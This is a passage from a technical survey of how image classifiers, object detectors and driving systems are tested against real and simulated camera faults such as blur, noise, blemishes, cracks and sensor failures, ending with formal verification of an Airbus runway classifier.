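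Their video tests, which are closer to a camera's working conditions, scored each model on its worst frame in a short run of nearly identical frames. Training against norm-bounded attacks raised effective robustness by 6.7 points on average in one of the two video collections. But it also lowered accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than models without the training.

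### Real blur

A direct test needs photographs with real faults. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 1,000 such photographs by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". They compared error rates on these photographs with the average across ImageNet-C's four blurs, using versions of ResNet-50 that differed in training or design.

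Two of the training methods recur in later work, and neither uses the benchmark's own corruptions. AugMix mixes simple operations, such as shifts and reduced colour depth, into the training images. DeepAugment passes the images through another network whose weights it has scrambled.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65% | 58.7% |
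| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| Training against norm-bounded attacks | 74% | 71.6% |

The methods that help with simulated blur also help with real blur. Across the nine versions of ResNet-50 in the comparison, the correlation between the two error rates is about 0.88. It rises to 0.96 without the version trained against norm-bounded attacks, which is much less accurate on clean images. The remaining eight have similar clean error rates, between 22.4% and 25.4%, so general accuracy cannot explain the correlation.

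The size of the improvement transfers less well. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced error by 20 points on simulated blur but only 7 on real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is fair if the benchmarks are used to choose between models. Error on simulated blur is a poor estimate of error on real blur, because the simulation overstates the standard model's error and understates the best model's.

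The Flickr set is also limited as evidence about a particular device. Nobody knows which lens, movement or focus error blurred each picture, and the set has no clean versions for comparison. It covers only blur, so the agreement may not extend to noise or exposure.

The same paper compares camera hardware using Google Street View pictures of shopfronts. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures from a newer camera system in North America had an error of 27.2% on similar pictures, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera system and 56.7% on pictures from France. The change of country raised the error far more than the change of camera, and data augmentation helped little with either. Both camera systems were presumably working properly, so the small effect of changing cameras does not show how a faulty camera would affect the error.

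### Faults made in the camera

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) changed the camera's settings instead of editing finished pictures. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each repeatedly, with the ceiling lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images.

In the test half, the camera used 27 combinations of three settings:

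- sensor sensitivity (ISO) of 250, 2,000 or 16,000
- exposure time of 1/4, 1/60 or 1/1,000 of a second
- aperture of f/5, f/9 or f/16

The camera also took five pictures of each image with automatic exposure. The noise and saturation therefore came from the sensor and passed through the camera's processing, which avoids the main weakness of adding noise to a finished picture.

A standard ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original files correctly. Its accuracy averaged 50.2% over the manual settings, with 80.1% at the best one, and was 32.2% with automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues explain that automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that please people, and some of the settings that worked best for the model looked far too bright to a human viewer. Exposure meters also rarely have to handle a bright screen in a dark room, so the loss may be smaller with other cameras and scenes.

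The researchers then fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to basic image editing raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. In this test, the gain on simulated faults did not carry over to real ones. Replacing half of the training images with photographs from the dark room, without any of the digital edits, raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8% and on ImageNet-C slightly, from 51.0% to 51.8%.

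A loss of 1.3 points is small for a test built on 1,000 original pictures, and the paper also reports a gain. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment reached 61.4% over the manual settings, 11 points more than the standard version. But it was also trained on more images, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. The safest conclusion is that a gain of five or six points on ImageNet-C does not guarantee better accuracy with a real sensor.

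The blur result and the ImageNet-ES result are compatible because the Flickr pictures test blur, while ImageNet-ES mainly tests exposure and noise. In ImageNet-ES, a fixed camera photographed still pictures on a flat screen. A quarter-second exposure therefore let in more light without causing motion blur, and a wide aperture could not throw the background out of focus.

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a glowing screen does not reflect light as real objects do. Their follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse to vary the lighting more. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes the newer test set as 192,000 photographs of printed pictures under six lighting conditions. Prints reflect the room's light, but they are still flat and motionless.

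### What a severity of 3 means

Hendrycks and Dietterich report no device measurements to support their five severity levels. The levels run from barely visible to destructive, and severity 3 motion blur is not tied to a particular exposure time or vibration. At the highest level, the image may no longer show enough to identify the object. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object.

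The same severity level can mean different things in different programs. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, applied two published functions, both called "Gaussian Blur", to the same photograph and found that their levels from 1 to 5 did not match. The steps between levels are also uneven within ImageNet-C. Becker and colleagues propose keeping the existing levels but publishing how much each one changes the picture. They did this for 59 degradation functions, and sorted them by whether the degradation comes from the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing, or the transmission of data.

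One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

PSNR = −10·log₁₀(MSE),

where MSE is the average squared change per pixel. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) used PSNR to set the levels of six new sensor faults. It aimed for about 25 at severity 1 and 12 to 14 at severity 5, to match ImageNet-C. A PSNR of 25 corresponds to a typical pixel change of 0.06, and a PSNR of 13 to a change of 0.22. This makes the new faults roughly comparable with the old ones, but it also copies a scale that never came from a device. Even after the adjustment, the new faults at severity 5 were often harsher than the older corruptions at the same level.

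Corruptions that change a picture equally can differ in how difficult they are for a model. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of systems that search for people in aerial photographs, simulates smoke and dust. At the highest severity, the two leave almost the same contrast in the picture (0.0475 and 0.0489), but one detector found 39% of the people under one and only 6% under the other. *AegisBench* states that its severity levels "span mild to severe" and do not correspond to measurements from real incidents.

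A severity scale fit for certification would be based on the camera and the conditions it operates in. The longest exposure and the fastest expected movement across the image determine the longest blur, and the smallest number of photons per pixel determines the strongest shot noise. For the road sign in the earlier example, with exposures of up to 20 milliseconds, the test should cover blur lengths up to 12 pixels. A regulator can't interpret a pass at "severity 3" until someone converts it into physical units like these. ImageNet-ES partly meets this standard because its levels are real camera settings, but Baek and colleagues chose them to cover a wide range rather than basing them on records of a camera in service.

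### Faults in combination

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, apart from the light JPEG compression it uses to store every image. Real faults overlap, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects, as the earlier test of an obstruction with windscreen distortion showed. Testing faults together is difficult because there are so many combinations. Three faults with six levels each, counting zero, require 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 tests. Of these, one has no fault, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three.

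*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) proposes running only the tests with one or two faults and predicting the results of the rest. If faults act independently, the predicted accuracy under several faults is the product of the accuracies under each one. A model that is right on 90% of images under one fault, 80% under a second and 70% under a third should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. This assumes that the model gets every clean image right, since otherwise the product includes its errors on clean images three times.

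If the accuracies measured with two faults differ from the products by more than chance allows, the faults are not independent. TestifAI then trains a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the results for one and two faults and uses it to estimate the others. On four image tasks and one language task, its error in estimating average robustness under three or four faults was below 7%, and it ran the model 60% to 80% fewer times.

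That can help find combinations worth testing, but it cannot replace the tests. The estimate for one dangerous combination may be further off than the average suggests, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel in an average. Testing pairs also cannot reveal failures that occur only when three faults combine. For small networks, a verifier can sometimes cover a whole range of combinations, as in Airbus's proofs for noise and brightness together.

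Knowledge of the camera could reduce the number of tests further. If the order of the faults matters, the 216 tests become 916, but a camera largely fixes the order, because motion blurs the light before the sensor adds noise. A program that adds noise before blur smooths the noise away, which makes the test too easy. Exposure control also links the severity of blur to that of noise, so many combinations in a regular grid describe pictures that the camera would rarely take. A tester can concentrate on the others.

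### Generated changes to the scene

In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) edit real photographs with a diffusion model, which generates pictures from text descriptions, instead of applying blur and noise functions. Their tool, SeFaR, starts from a requirement, such as that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. It changes details that should make no difference, checks whether the vision model being tested still meets the requirement, and looks for what the failures have in common. In driving pictures, changing the vehicle ahead to blue, green or teal consistently caused failures, and so did turning it into a truck. In pictures from Mars rovers, an added dust storm made a model miss large rocks. These edits change the scene rather than simulate a camera fault. Because a text description such as "dust storm" has no physical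 unit, the method can find a weakness but cannot establish how much dust, or how many pixels of blur, a model tolerates.

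## Injecting camera failures into object detectors and simulated cars

Another way to choose test faults is to start from the camera. Ceccarelli and Secci listed what can go wrong in each part of a vehicle camera, then wrote software that imitates the effects on images. They measured how much worse object detectors perform on the damaged images, and how often a simulated car crashes when it sees only those images.

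### A fault list from the parts of a camera

They drew up the list by failure mode and effects analysis, a standard tool in reliability engineering. An engineer goes through a device part by part, lists how each part can fail, traces the effect on the device's output, ranks the failures by risk and deals with the worst. For the camera this produced 26 faults:

- lens: wrong brightness, blur, failed vibration reduction, cracks and scratches, dirt, flare, raindrops
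- lens or camera body: condensation, ice, heat, sand, salt water, wind damage, water inside the housing
- camera body: electrical overload
- Bayer filter: loss of the colour filtering
- image sensor: dead pixels, banding (a pattern of parallel lines), dust spots, and bright lines caused by damage from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses
- ISP: no output at all, or no demosaicing, noise reduction, sharpening, correction of lens distortion or correction of colour fringes

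Ceccarelli and Secci left out the risk ranking because they had no reference data to base it on. The list therefore covers how a camera can fail but not how often, and an applicant for certification would need both.

They kept 15 faults for the experiments. They merged two with others that look the same and dropped nine, for reasons such as the fault producing no picture, having effects too varied to simulate, or being very rare in vehicles. Wind damage, which they dropped as rare, is the only fault on the list that shifts the picture, so the experiments did not test a camera that has moved in its mount.

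The 15 faults have 130 settings in total, including 25 for blur and 10 for brightness. Blur, brightness and noise have numerical parameters, which makes them semantic perturbations. For dirt, cracks, raindrops, ice and condensation, the software lays a ready-made picture over the photograph, so the severity depends on which picture the tester chooses.

### What six detectors lost

The photographs came from KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car in Karlsruhe. Four of the detectors (FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and ResNet50) use one camera. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, use a stereo pair, and for these Ceccarelli and Secci damaged the photographs from only one camera.

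The score was average precision (AP) for cars. Precision is the share of a detector's reported cars that are real, and recall is the share of real cars that it finds. Reporting cars it is less sure of usually raises a detector's recall but lowers its precision. AP averages the precision over 40 evenly spaced levels of recall. If a detector keeps a precision of 90% until it has found 80% of the cars and never finds the rest, its AP is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. On KITTI, a reported car counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70%.

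Large changes in brightness drastically reduced AP for all six detectors, and strong blur had a similar effect. At one blur setting, no detector scored above 60%. A person could still make out the vehicles at that setting, so it is a fair test by the standard of Hu and colleagues.

Flare reduced FastBox's AP from 87% to 60% and SqueezeDet+'s from 89% to 57%. The stereo detectors lost at most 13 points, probably because the undamaged camera still captured what the flare covered. The second camera did not help with wrong brightness, which affects the whole picture.

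Most scratches and dirt did little harm. With 500 dead pixels, the largest drop was from 88% to 84%, and banding caused no larger drop. Disp R-CNN's three-dimensional score rose from about 58% to 63% under one dead-pixel setting, so a change of a few points on a test set of 500 images may be due to chance.

Removing colour caused the most surprising loss. AP fell below 10% for all four single-camera detectors, although people easily find cars in black-and-white photographs. None of the detectors had been trained on images with altered colours, so the loss may reflect a gap in their training rather than a limit of the camera.

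Missing demosaicing produced several scores of zero, partly because the simulation enlarged the image and some detectors could not process the new size. Tests of this kind have to distinguish such processing failures from detection errors.

### The same faults in a simulated car

Ceccarelli and Secci then moved to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used an existing driving agent that receives one small image (384 by 160 pixels) and the car's speed at each step. The agent predicts five points along the road ahead, and a controller converts them into steering, throttle and braking. In this closed-loop test, they damaged every image before the agent received it.

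The car had to reach a destination in a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. It drove 50 straight routes, 50 with one turn and 50 longer ones, first with clean images and then with each of 17 fault settings. The 2,700 runs took about 80 hours of simulated driving. A run failed if the car hit something or took longer than it would at an average of 10 km/h.

With clean images the car had four collisions in 150 runs. It had five with a single dead pixel and six with banding, but these differences are too small to be meaningful. The worst results came from completely black images, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. The agent had been trained on blurred and noisy images, but it still did badly when the blur and noise were this severe.

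Even with black images, the car completed some of the straight routes by driving ahead, because nothing was in the way. A success rate therefore means little without the success rate of a car given only black images on the same routes. Most collisions happened on turns, where the agent needs the image to plan a path. The agent could generally still avoid a vehicle directly in front.

The detectors tolerated most of the broken-lens scratches, but the broken-lens setting in CARLA was among the five worst for the driving agent. The two experiments used different models, image sizes and tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. But it does show that a fault detectors handle well can still be serious for driving.

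### Debris on the sensor and a limit for the factory

A camera factory must decide how bad a defect has to be before it scraps the part. Augustine, Schwab and colleagues studied this question for blemishes, the dark spots that appear when debris settles on the image sensor during production, in *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving* (2024). Several of the researchers work for the car-parts supplier Valeo.

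They describe the loss of light at a distance r from the centre of the blemish, with r scaled to the blemish's size, as

f(r) = Q·exp(−(r²/2)^P).

Q is the fraction of brightness lost at the centre of the spot, so Q = 0.9 makes the darkest pixel 90% darker. P sets the spot's shape, which fades outwards along a bell curve at P = 1 and approaches a flat disc with a sharp edge as P grows. The formula matched the brightness values of a real blemish well enough that a statistical test found no significant difference, but a single example cannot represent the variety of particles in a factory.

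Augustine and colleagues tested YOLOv5m, a widely used open detector. They trained it further on clean images from BDD100K, a large set of driving pictures, so that it would not learn to ignore blemishes. In the stress test they placed a blemish on every object. Blemishes up to 10 pixels wide had no noticeable effect. At 50 pixels, darkening by 10% barely changed average precision, but darkening by 90% raised the share of missed objects by almost 13 percentage points. For the largest quarter of objects, which are mostly the nearest, even these blemishes changed the results by no more than about one point.

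A second test scattered dark blemishes at random. When they covered 1% of the picture, the detector missed at most about one more object in 100. On a 1,280 by 720 pixel picture, that is about 29 blemishes, each 20 pixels wide.

To turn these results into a quality requirement, the manufacturer decides how much loss it will accept, for instance one percentage point. It then finds the width and darkness at which the loss in the stress test exceeds that limit. For missed objects, Augustine and colleagues found a critical width of 20 pixels and a critical darkening of 10%. When they measured average precision instead, the critical darkening was 30%. A production line can check every camera against such limits without running the detector.

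The stress test is deliberately pessimistic, so the researchers also weight each limit by the chance that a blemish covers an object. About 11% of randomly placed blemishes landed on an object, almost always a large one, and large objects tolerate blemishes best. This calculation treats all positions alike, but a blemish stays in the same place in every frame. If it sits near the horizon, where small, distant cars tend to appear, it can hide one for seconds at a time. A factory could reasonably set a stricter limit for that part of the sensor.

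The limit is also specific to one detector, YOLOv5m, which missed 31% of the cars even in clean pictures. Augustine and colleagues expect commercial models to handle minor defects better. If a carmaker installs a new model after the cameras have left the factory, someone has to repeat the test to check whether the old limit still holds.

### Cracked glass

Cracks are harder to describe with a formula, so *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari, 2026) simulates how they spread. The program fills a pane with 10,000 random points, connects them into triangles and applies a force at one point. Stress travels along the triangles' edges, and the most heavily stressed points form the crack. A rendering step calculates how the crack reflects light, then blurs the crack because glass directly in front of the lens is out of focus.

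The study compared 10,000 simulated patterns with 10,000 variations of 65 real crack images from a picture website. The table gives average precision (AP) in per cent, where a detection counts if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The detectors were YOLOv8 for the KITTI images and PVTv2 for the BDD100K images.

| Objects | Clean | Real cracks | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, KITTI | 25.6 | 69.7 | 17.8 |
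| Cars, KITTI | 59.0 | 50.7 | 57.7 |
| Pedestrians, BDD100K | 66.5 | 54.3 | 26.0 |
| Cars, BDD100K | 80.4 | 70.1 | 56.8 |

The simulation predicts the size of the loss poorly. It understates the effect on cars in KITTI and greatly overstates the effect on pedestrians in BDD100K. In KITTI, real cracks appear to make pedestrians much easier to detect. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a crack can add a clear edge. In their recording through a damaged windscreen, a crack raised a detector's confidence in a car from 0.75 to 0.92. Another possible reason is that they scored only the objects behind each crack, so the columns may not cover the same pedestrians.

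They also report that the simulated and real patterns are statistically similar as images, but the table shows that two sets of cracks can be similar by such a measure and still affect a detector very differently.

### PerturbationDrive and its benchmark

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, aimed to compare as many simulated image changes as possible. They found 38 types in a literature search, including noise, blur, fog, shifted images, black patches and false colours. They built these into an open-source library, PerturbationDrive, which can alter stored images or the live camera feed of a simulated car.

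The researchers inspected each type of image alteration by eye and removed those that could hide the road or turn the scene upside down, because they wanted to keep only images that a good driver could have coped with. This excluded rotation, shearing, mirroring and two methods based on generative models. Zoom blur took 96 milliseconds per frame when the simulator allowed 33, and the delay alone could have caused a crash, so they removed it too, leaving 32 types.

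The filter is sensible but too coarse for camera faults. It removed 180-degree rotations from the benchmark, which are useless as tests, but it also removed rotations of one or two degrees, which a bent bracket produces.

Each type of perturbation has five severities. The researchers increased a perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just below that as the maximum, and divided the range evenly. These severities are less precise than the human limits that Hu and colleagues measured.

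The tests covered two kinds of system. SegFormer assigns every pixel of a stored image to a class such as road or vehicle. Its score is the overlap between predicted and true areas divided by their combined area (intersection over union, IoU), averaged over the classes. DAVE-2 is a small network that turns each camera image into steering and throttle commands. For each perturbation, it drove ten roads at each of five severities, for a total of 50 runs in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

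| Perturbation | SegFormer IoU | DAVE-2 success, Udacity | DAVE-2 success, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Motion blur | 0.63 | 84% | 94% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Shifted image | not tested | 20% | 64% |

Noise greatly degraded SegFormer's performance but had little effect on DAVE-2. Snow hardly affected SegFormer but made DAVE-2 leave the lane in 35 of 50 Udacity runs. Results also differed between the two simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way the simulated cars move, although each simulator also had its own trained version of DAVE-2. A result from one simulated vehicle may not hold for another, even with the same network design and perturbation.

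The paper states that all the perturbations exposed failures, but zigzag lines caused none in either simulator and left SegFormer's score unchanged. The success rate can also understate a perturbation's effect, because it does not include steering jitter. With Gaussian noise in Udacity, the successful runs had an average jitter of 45%, compared with 3% on clean images, a difference a passenger would notice.

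*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2025) later added effects that persist from frame to frame. Simulated raindrops land on the lens, slide down and merge instead of appearing at random in each frame, so a droplet can cover the same part of the road for several frames, as on a real lens. The paper also added options to place a perturbation on the parts of the image that most influence the network, or to use an evolutionary algorithm to search for combinations of road, perturbation and severity that make the car fail. This search is good at finding failures, but because it targets them, its results cannot be used as a failure rate.

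### What retraining changed

Lambertenghi and colleagues also trained both models further on perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog, from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain, and from 0.66 to 0.72 on clean images.

While DAVE-2 drove two new roads with perturbed images, a conventional controller that knew the car's true position calculated the correct commands. The network then trained on the images and those commands. On a set of test roads in Udacity, its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. In clear weather it rose from 64% to 78%, a difference of only two failures, and jitter rose from 2.3% to 5.2%.

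These gains are large, but the experiment doesn't show how much of them came from the perturbations. Both models also trained on additional scenes or roads, and no comparison model was trained on clean versions of the same material. The perturbations included artificial fog and snow, so the models had already trained on effects similar to some of the test weather. Because the test weather was simulated, the experiment also doesn't show how the retrained models would perform in real rain.

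### Why stored images and driving tests disagree

SegFormer and DAVE-2 perform different tasks, so their results do not prove that accuracy on stored images is misleading. But there are good reasons to expect disagreement even for a single system. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) lists four things that the usual detection scores leave out.

Recall does not measure the timing of missed detections. Suppose a detector checks 20 frames a second for ten seconds and misses the car ahead in 20 of the 200 frames. Its recall is 90% whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. Tracking software can bridge scattered misses, but if they are consecutive, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres without detecting the car ahead. A fixed spot of dirt is likely to cause these dangerous consecutive misses.

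The direction of a position error also matters, but IoU does not measure it. If a four-metre car is one metre closer than the detector reports, the true and reported outlines overlap by three metres out of a combined five, an IoU of 0.6. The IoU is the same if the car is one metre farther away than reported, but the first error delays braking while the second only makes it earlier.

A detection score also gives a parked car across the street the same weight as a child stepping into the lane. And the effect of an error depends on the planner, the software that makes the driving decisions. One planner may brake for every false detection, while another may ignore brief ones but respond badly when the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian.

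Simulated driving also includes feedback, which tests on stored images leave out. A small steering error changes the camera's view, possibly to one that was rare in the network's training data, and the next error can then be larger. This may be why shifting the image harmed DAVE-2 so much, since the network steers by where the road appears in the image.

Closed-loop tests are slow, their results depend on the routes, and a car can succeed by luck, as the blind car in CARLA did. Even 50 runs without a failure would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on similar runs is below about 6%. Testers can cover far more severities and scenes with stored images, which makes these better for finding where the model begins to fail. Driving tests are then needed to establish which of those failures matter.

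### Whether lidar compensates for a faulty camera

Many automated vehicles combine cameras with lidar. Tian, Ding and colleagues tested one such system, Baidu's Apollo, in a simulator (*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). They modelled 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults, and generated 100 traffic scenarios for each.

They first ran each scenario without a fault, and repeated it with the fault only if Apollo drove safely. Violations were colliding, obstructing another road user, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach the destination. Tian and colleagues criticise the CARLA experiments of Ceccarelli and Secci for not checking whether the faults caused the violations. This criticism is fairly weak, because Ceccarelli and Secci did repeat the same runs with clean images and recorded only four collisions in them.

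A genetic algorithm searched for dangerous fault severities, starting with random settings. It kept the settings that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from its normal path, then combined and altered them. A fault counted against Apollo in a scenario only if more than five settings caused a violation. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Faulty sensor | Fault | Scenarios with violations, out of 100 |
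|---|---|---|
| Camera | Broken lens | 34.2 |
| Camera | Colour noise from the ISP | 33.3 |
| Camera | Overexposure | 28.1 |
| Camera | Blur | 25.0 |
| Camera | Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |
| Camera | Rotated in its mount | 0.6 |
| Camera | Mist on the lens | 0.2 |
| Lidar | Rotated in its mount | 95.0 |
| Lidar | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Lidar | Noise from internal circuits | 51.0 |

Lidar seems to compensate for some camera faults but not for others. Apollo takes the positions of obstacles mainly from lidar, so rotating the camera has little effect, but rotating the lidar is disastrous. A system that relied on its camera alone for positions would lack this protection. When a camera fault destroys objects' outlines, Apollo can misclassify or miss them despite the lidar, especially when nearby road users change their movement.

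Lidar cannot supply colour. A faulty white balance caused violations in about nine scenarios. When the picture turned reddish, Apollo mistook green traffic lights for red and stopped at the junction. With a yellowish tint, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove on.

The second sensor also helps less when one cause affects both. A strong headlight can overexpose the camera and blind the lidar at once, and Tian and colleagues found that this combination significantly increased the number of violations. Multiplying the two sensors' failure probabilities in a safety argument would be wrong here, because that is only valid if they fail independently.

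These counts don't measure the probability of an accident, because the algorithm searched for the worst settings within ranges that the researchers chose. A fault that looked harmless might prove dangerous over a wider range. The researchers also didn't run Apollo with cameras alone under the same faults, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the lidar contributed.

The researchers checked some of the results on a real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes as other road users. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved the lidar and shone a bright lamp at both sensors. On average, 60% of the selected violations recurred with the covered lens, 62% with confetti, about 80% with the misaligned lidar and 92% with the lamp. This is better evidence than most simulation studies provide. But the researchers chose only faults that had caused many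 violations in simulation, so they did not check whether faults that looked harmless in simulation are harmless on the road.

### Injecting errors after the detector

All of these tests change the sensor data and let the perception software process the result. A cheaper method skips the image and changes the list of detected objects. Piazzoni and colleagues call the component that does this a perception error model. If W is the true list of objects around the car and E the error made by the sensors and the perception software together, the car receives W + E. Its response is

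R = D(W + E),

where D is the software that decides how to drive. The simulator already knows W, so the error model only has to generate a realistic E. It can delete a pedestrian, move a car by a metre or change a lorry into a bus.

The main saving is in computing, because the simulator no longer has to render each camera image or run a neural network on it. Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* that rendering takes too much computing for the huge numbers of scenario variations that safety ratings and regulations now require. They work at Volvo Cars, the driving-software company Zenseact and the Dutch research organisation TNO.

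Their error model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability on each link. Fog, distance and droplets on the lens reduce an object's contrast, and darkness adds noise. If the ratio of the remaining contrast to the noise is below 3, it is too low for detection, while a ratio above 6 is normally enough. A separate chain converts lost sharpness into errors in size and position, and another merges two vehicles into one when their outlines overlap in the image.

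Fei and colleagues tried the model in three scenarios. In the first, the simulated vehicle approached a stationary car in darkness. It lost sight of the car repeatedly but braked almost exactly as it did with perfect detection. In the second, it followed a moving car in fog and rain. Its speed hardly changed, although its acceleration became uneven. In the third, the car ahead changed lanes to reveal another in front of it. The model merged the two into one wide object that appeared closer than either, and the simulated vehicle braked unnecessarily, a reaction that a simulation with perfect detection would not have shown.

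The result shows how the driving software responds if the detector merges two cars, but not how often a real detector does so, because Fei and colleagues based the probabilities on physical relationships and engineering assumptions and have not yet calibrated them with sensor data. Piazzoni and colleagues instead estimate the errors from recorded driving data. Their model therefore reflects real performance, but only in the recorded conditions, which may include few or no camera faults.

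Supporters of the method correctly argue that a simulation doesn't need realistic images if its errors follow the same distribution as the real ones. This condition is hard to meet because the distribution includes how errors persist over time. Suppose an error model misses a car in 20% of frames and draws each frame independently. At 20 frames a second, the chance of missing the car in every frame of a given second is 0.2^20, or about one in 100 trillion. On a real camera, a smear of mud in the wrong place could hide the car for a full second on the first day of driving.

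An error model also needs updating whenever the detector changes, and it can't reveal a weakness that nobody has measured or thought of. Engineers probably wouldn't have predicted that detectors lose nearly all their accuracy on grey pictures, but tests with damaged images exposed this weakness. Once testers have measured such an effect at several severities, they can add it to an error model and run the model in thousands of traffic situations.

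## Airbus's runway object classifier: proofs for brightness, contrast and noise

Tests on damaged images cover only the severities that someone tries, but for some faults a verifier can check every severity in a range at once. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus, used this method on a prototype Airbus classifier. The classifier recognises objects in camera images and could take over some of the pilots' work during taxiing. The researchers checked it against changes in brightness and contrast and against noise, and proved that most of its correct answers withstand large changes in brightness. They could prove little about noise and concluded that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to it, but that conclusion does not follow from their proofs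 for the noise that a camera produces.

### The query and its answers

A verifier takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a description of a wrong output, and searches for a permitted input that produces that output. For a photograph of an aircraft, for example, it checks whether any brightness shift between −0.1 and 0.1 gives another class a score at least as high as "aircraft". The verifier proves that no such shift exists, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time or memory (a timeout) without an answer.

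Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a proof is much harder, so users usually have to trust the verifier's code. The annual competition for verifiers therefore penalizes mistakes heavily. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

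Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds every result. An image very close to the border between two classes can therefore pass on one machine and fail on another. The 2026 competition specified one version of the software that runs the networks, and used a separate category for counterexamples that work only within a tolerance of 0.0001. An aircraft maker would have to show that a proof about the exact network still holds on the aircraft's computer.

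### Rectified linear units, bounds and splitting

The proofs are difficult mostly because of the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is "inactive" and outputs 0 when its input is negative, and is "active" and passes its input on unchanged when the input is positive. If the state of every unit were known, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and standard methods would find its worst case quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states (*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). The Airbus classifier has about 8,000 units, so the upper limit is a number with more than 2,400 digits.

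Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose a fault has one parameter b between −1 and 1, two units compute u = max(0, b) and v = max(0, −b), and the correct class leads by 1.5 − u − v. Only one unit can be active at a time, so u + v never exceeds 1 and the lead never falls below 0.5. A crude bound treats the units separately. Since each can reach 1, it allows a lead as low as −0.5, and the proof fails even though the correct class always leads.

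The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem at b = 0. In the upper half v is 0 and u is at most 1, and in the lower half these are swapped, so the lead is at least 0.5 in both. Alternatively, the verifier can use sloped bounds that depend on b. On this range u is at most (1 + b)/2 and v is at most (1 − b)/2. The b cancels when these are added, so u + v is at most 1, which proves the property without splitting. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines the two methods by adjusting the slopes to tighten the bounds and splitting the problem where they are still too loose.

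Elboher and colleagues used another verifier, Marabou, which can apply a procedure called Reluplex. Reluplex first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU rule, and then splits units into cases only when it has to. *Reluplex* (2017) demonstrated the procedure on networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, built for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. The number of splits still grows exponentially in the worst case, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains.

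### Adding the fault as a first layer

Ordinary verifiers accept a separate range for each input number. This suits a norm-bounded perturbation, in which each pixel varies independently, but in a brightness change all the pixels move together. An extra layer in front of the network solves the problem:

1. Take one photograph and treat its pixel values x as constants.
2. Create a new input b, with a permitted range from −β to β.
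3. Let the new layer compute x + b for every pixel.
4. Feed the result into the original network, whose weights stay the same.

The verifier needs no changes, because its task is still to check a network, now slightly longer and with a single free input. Elboher and colleagues also kept the pixels as inputs, fixed at the photograph's values, so one extended network worked for every photograph. If each pixel may instead vary by up to ε around its value, the same network can be used to verify robustness to noise and brightness changes together.

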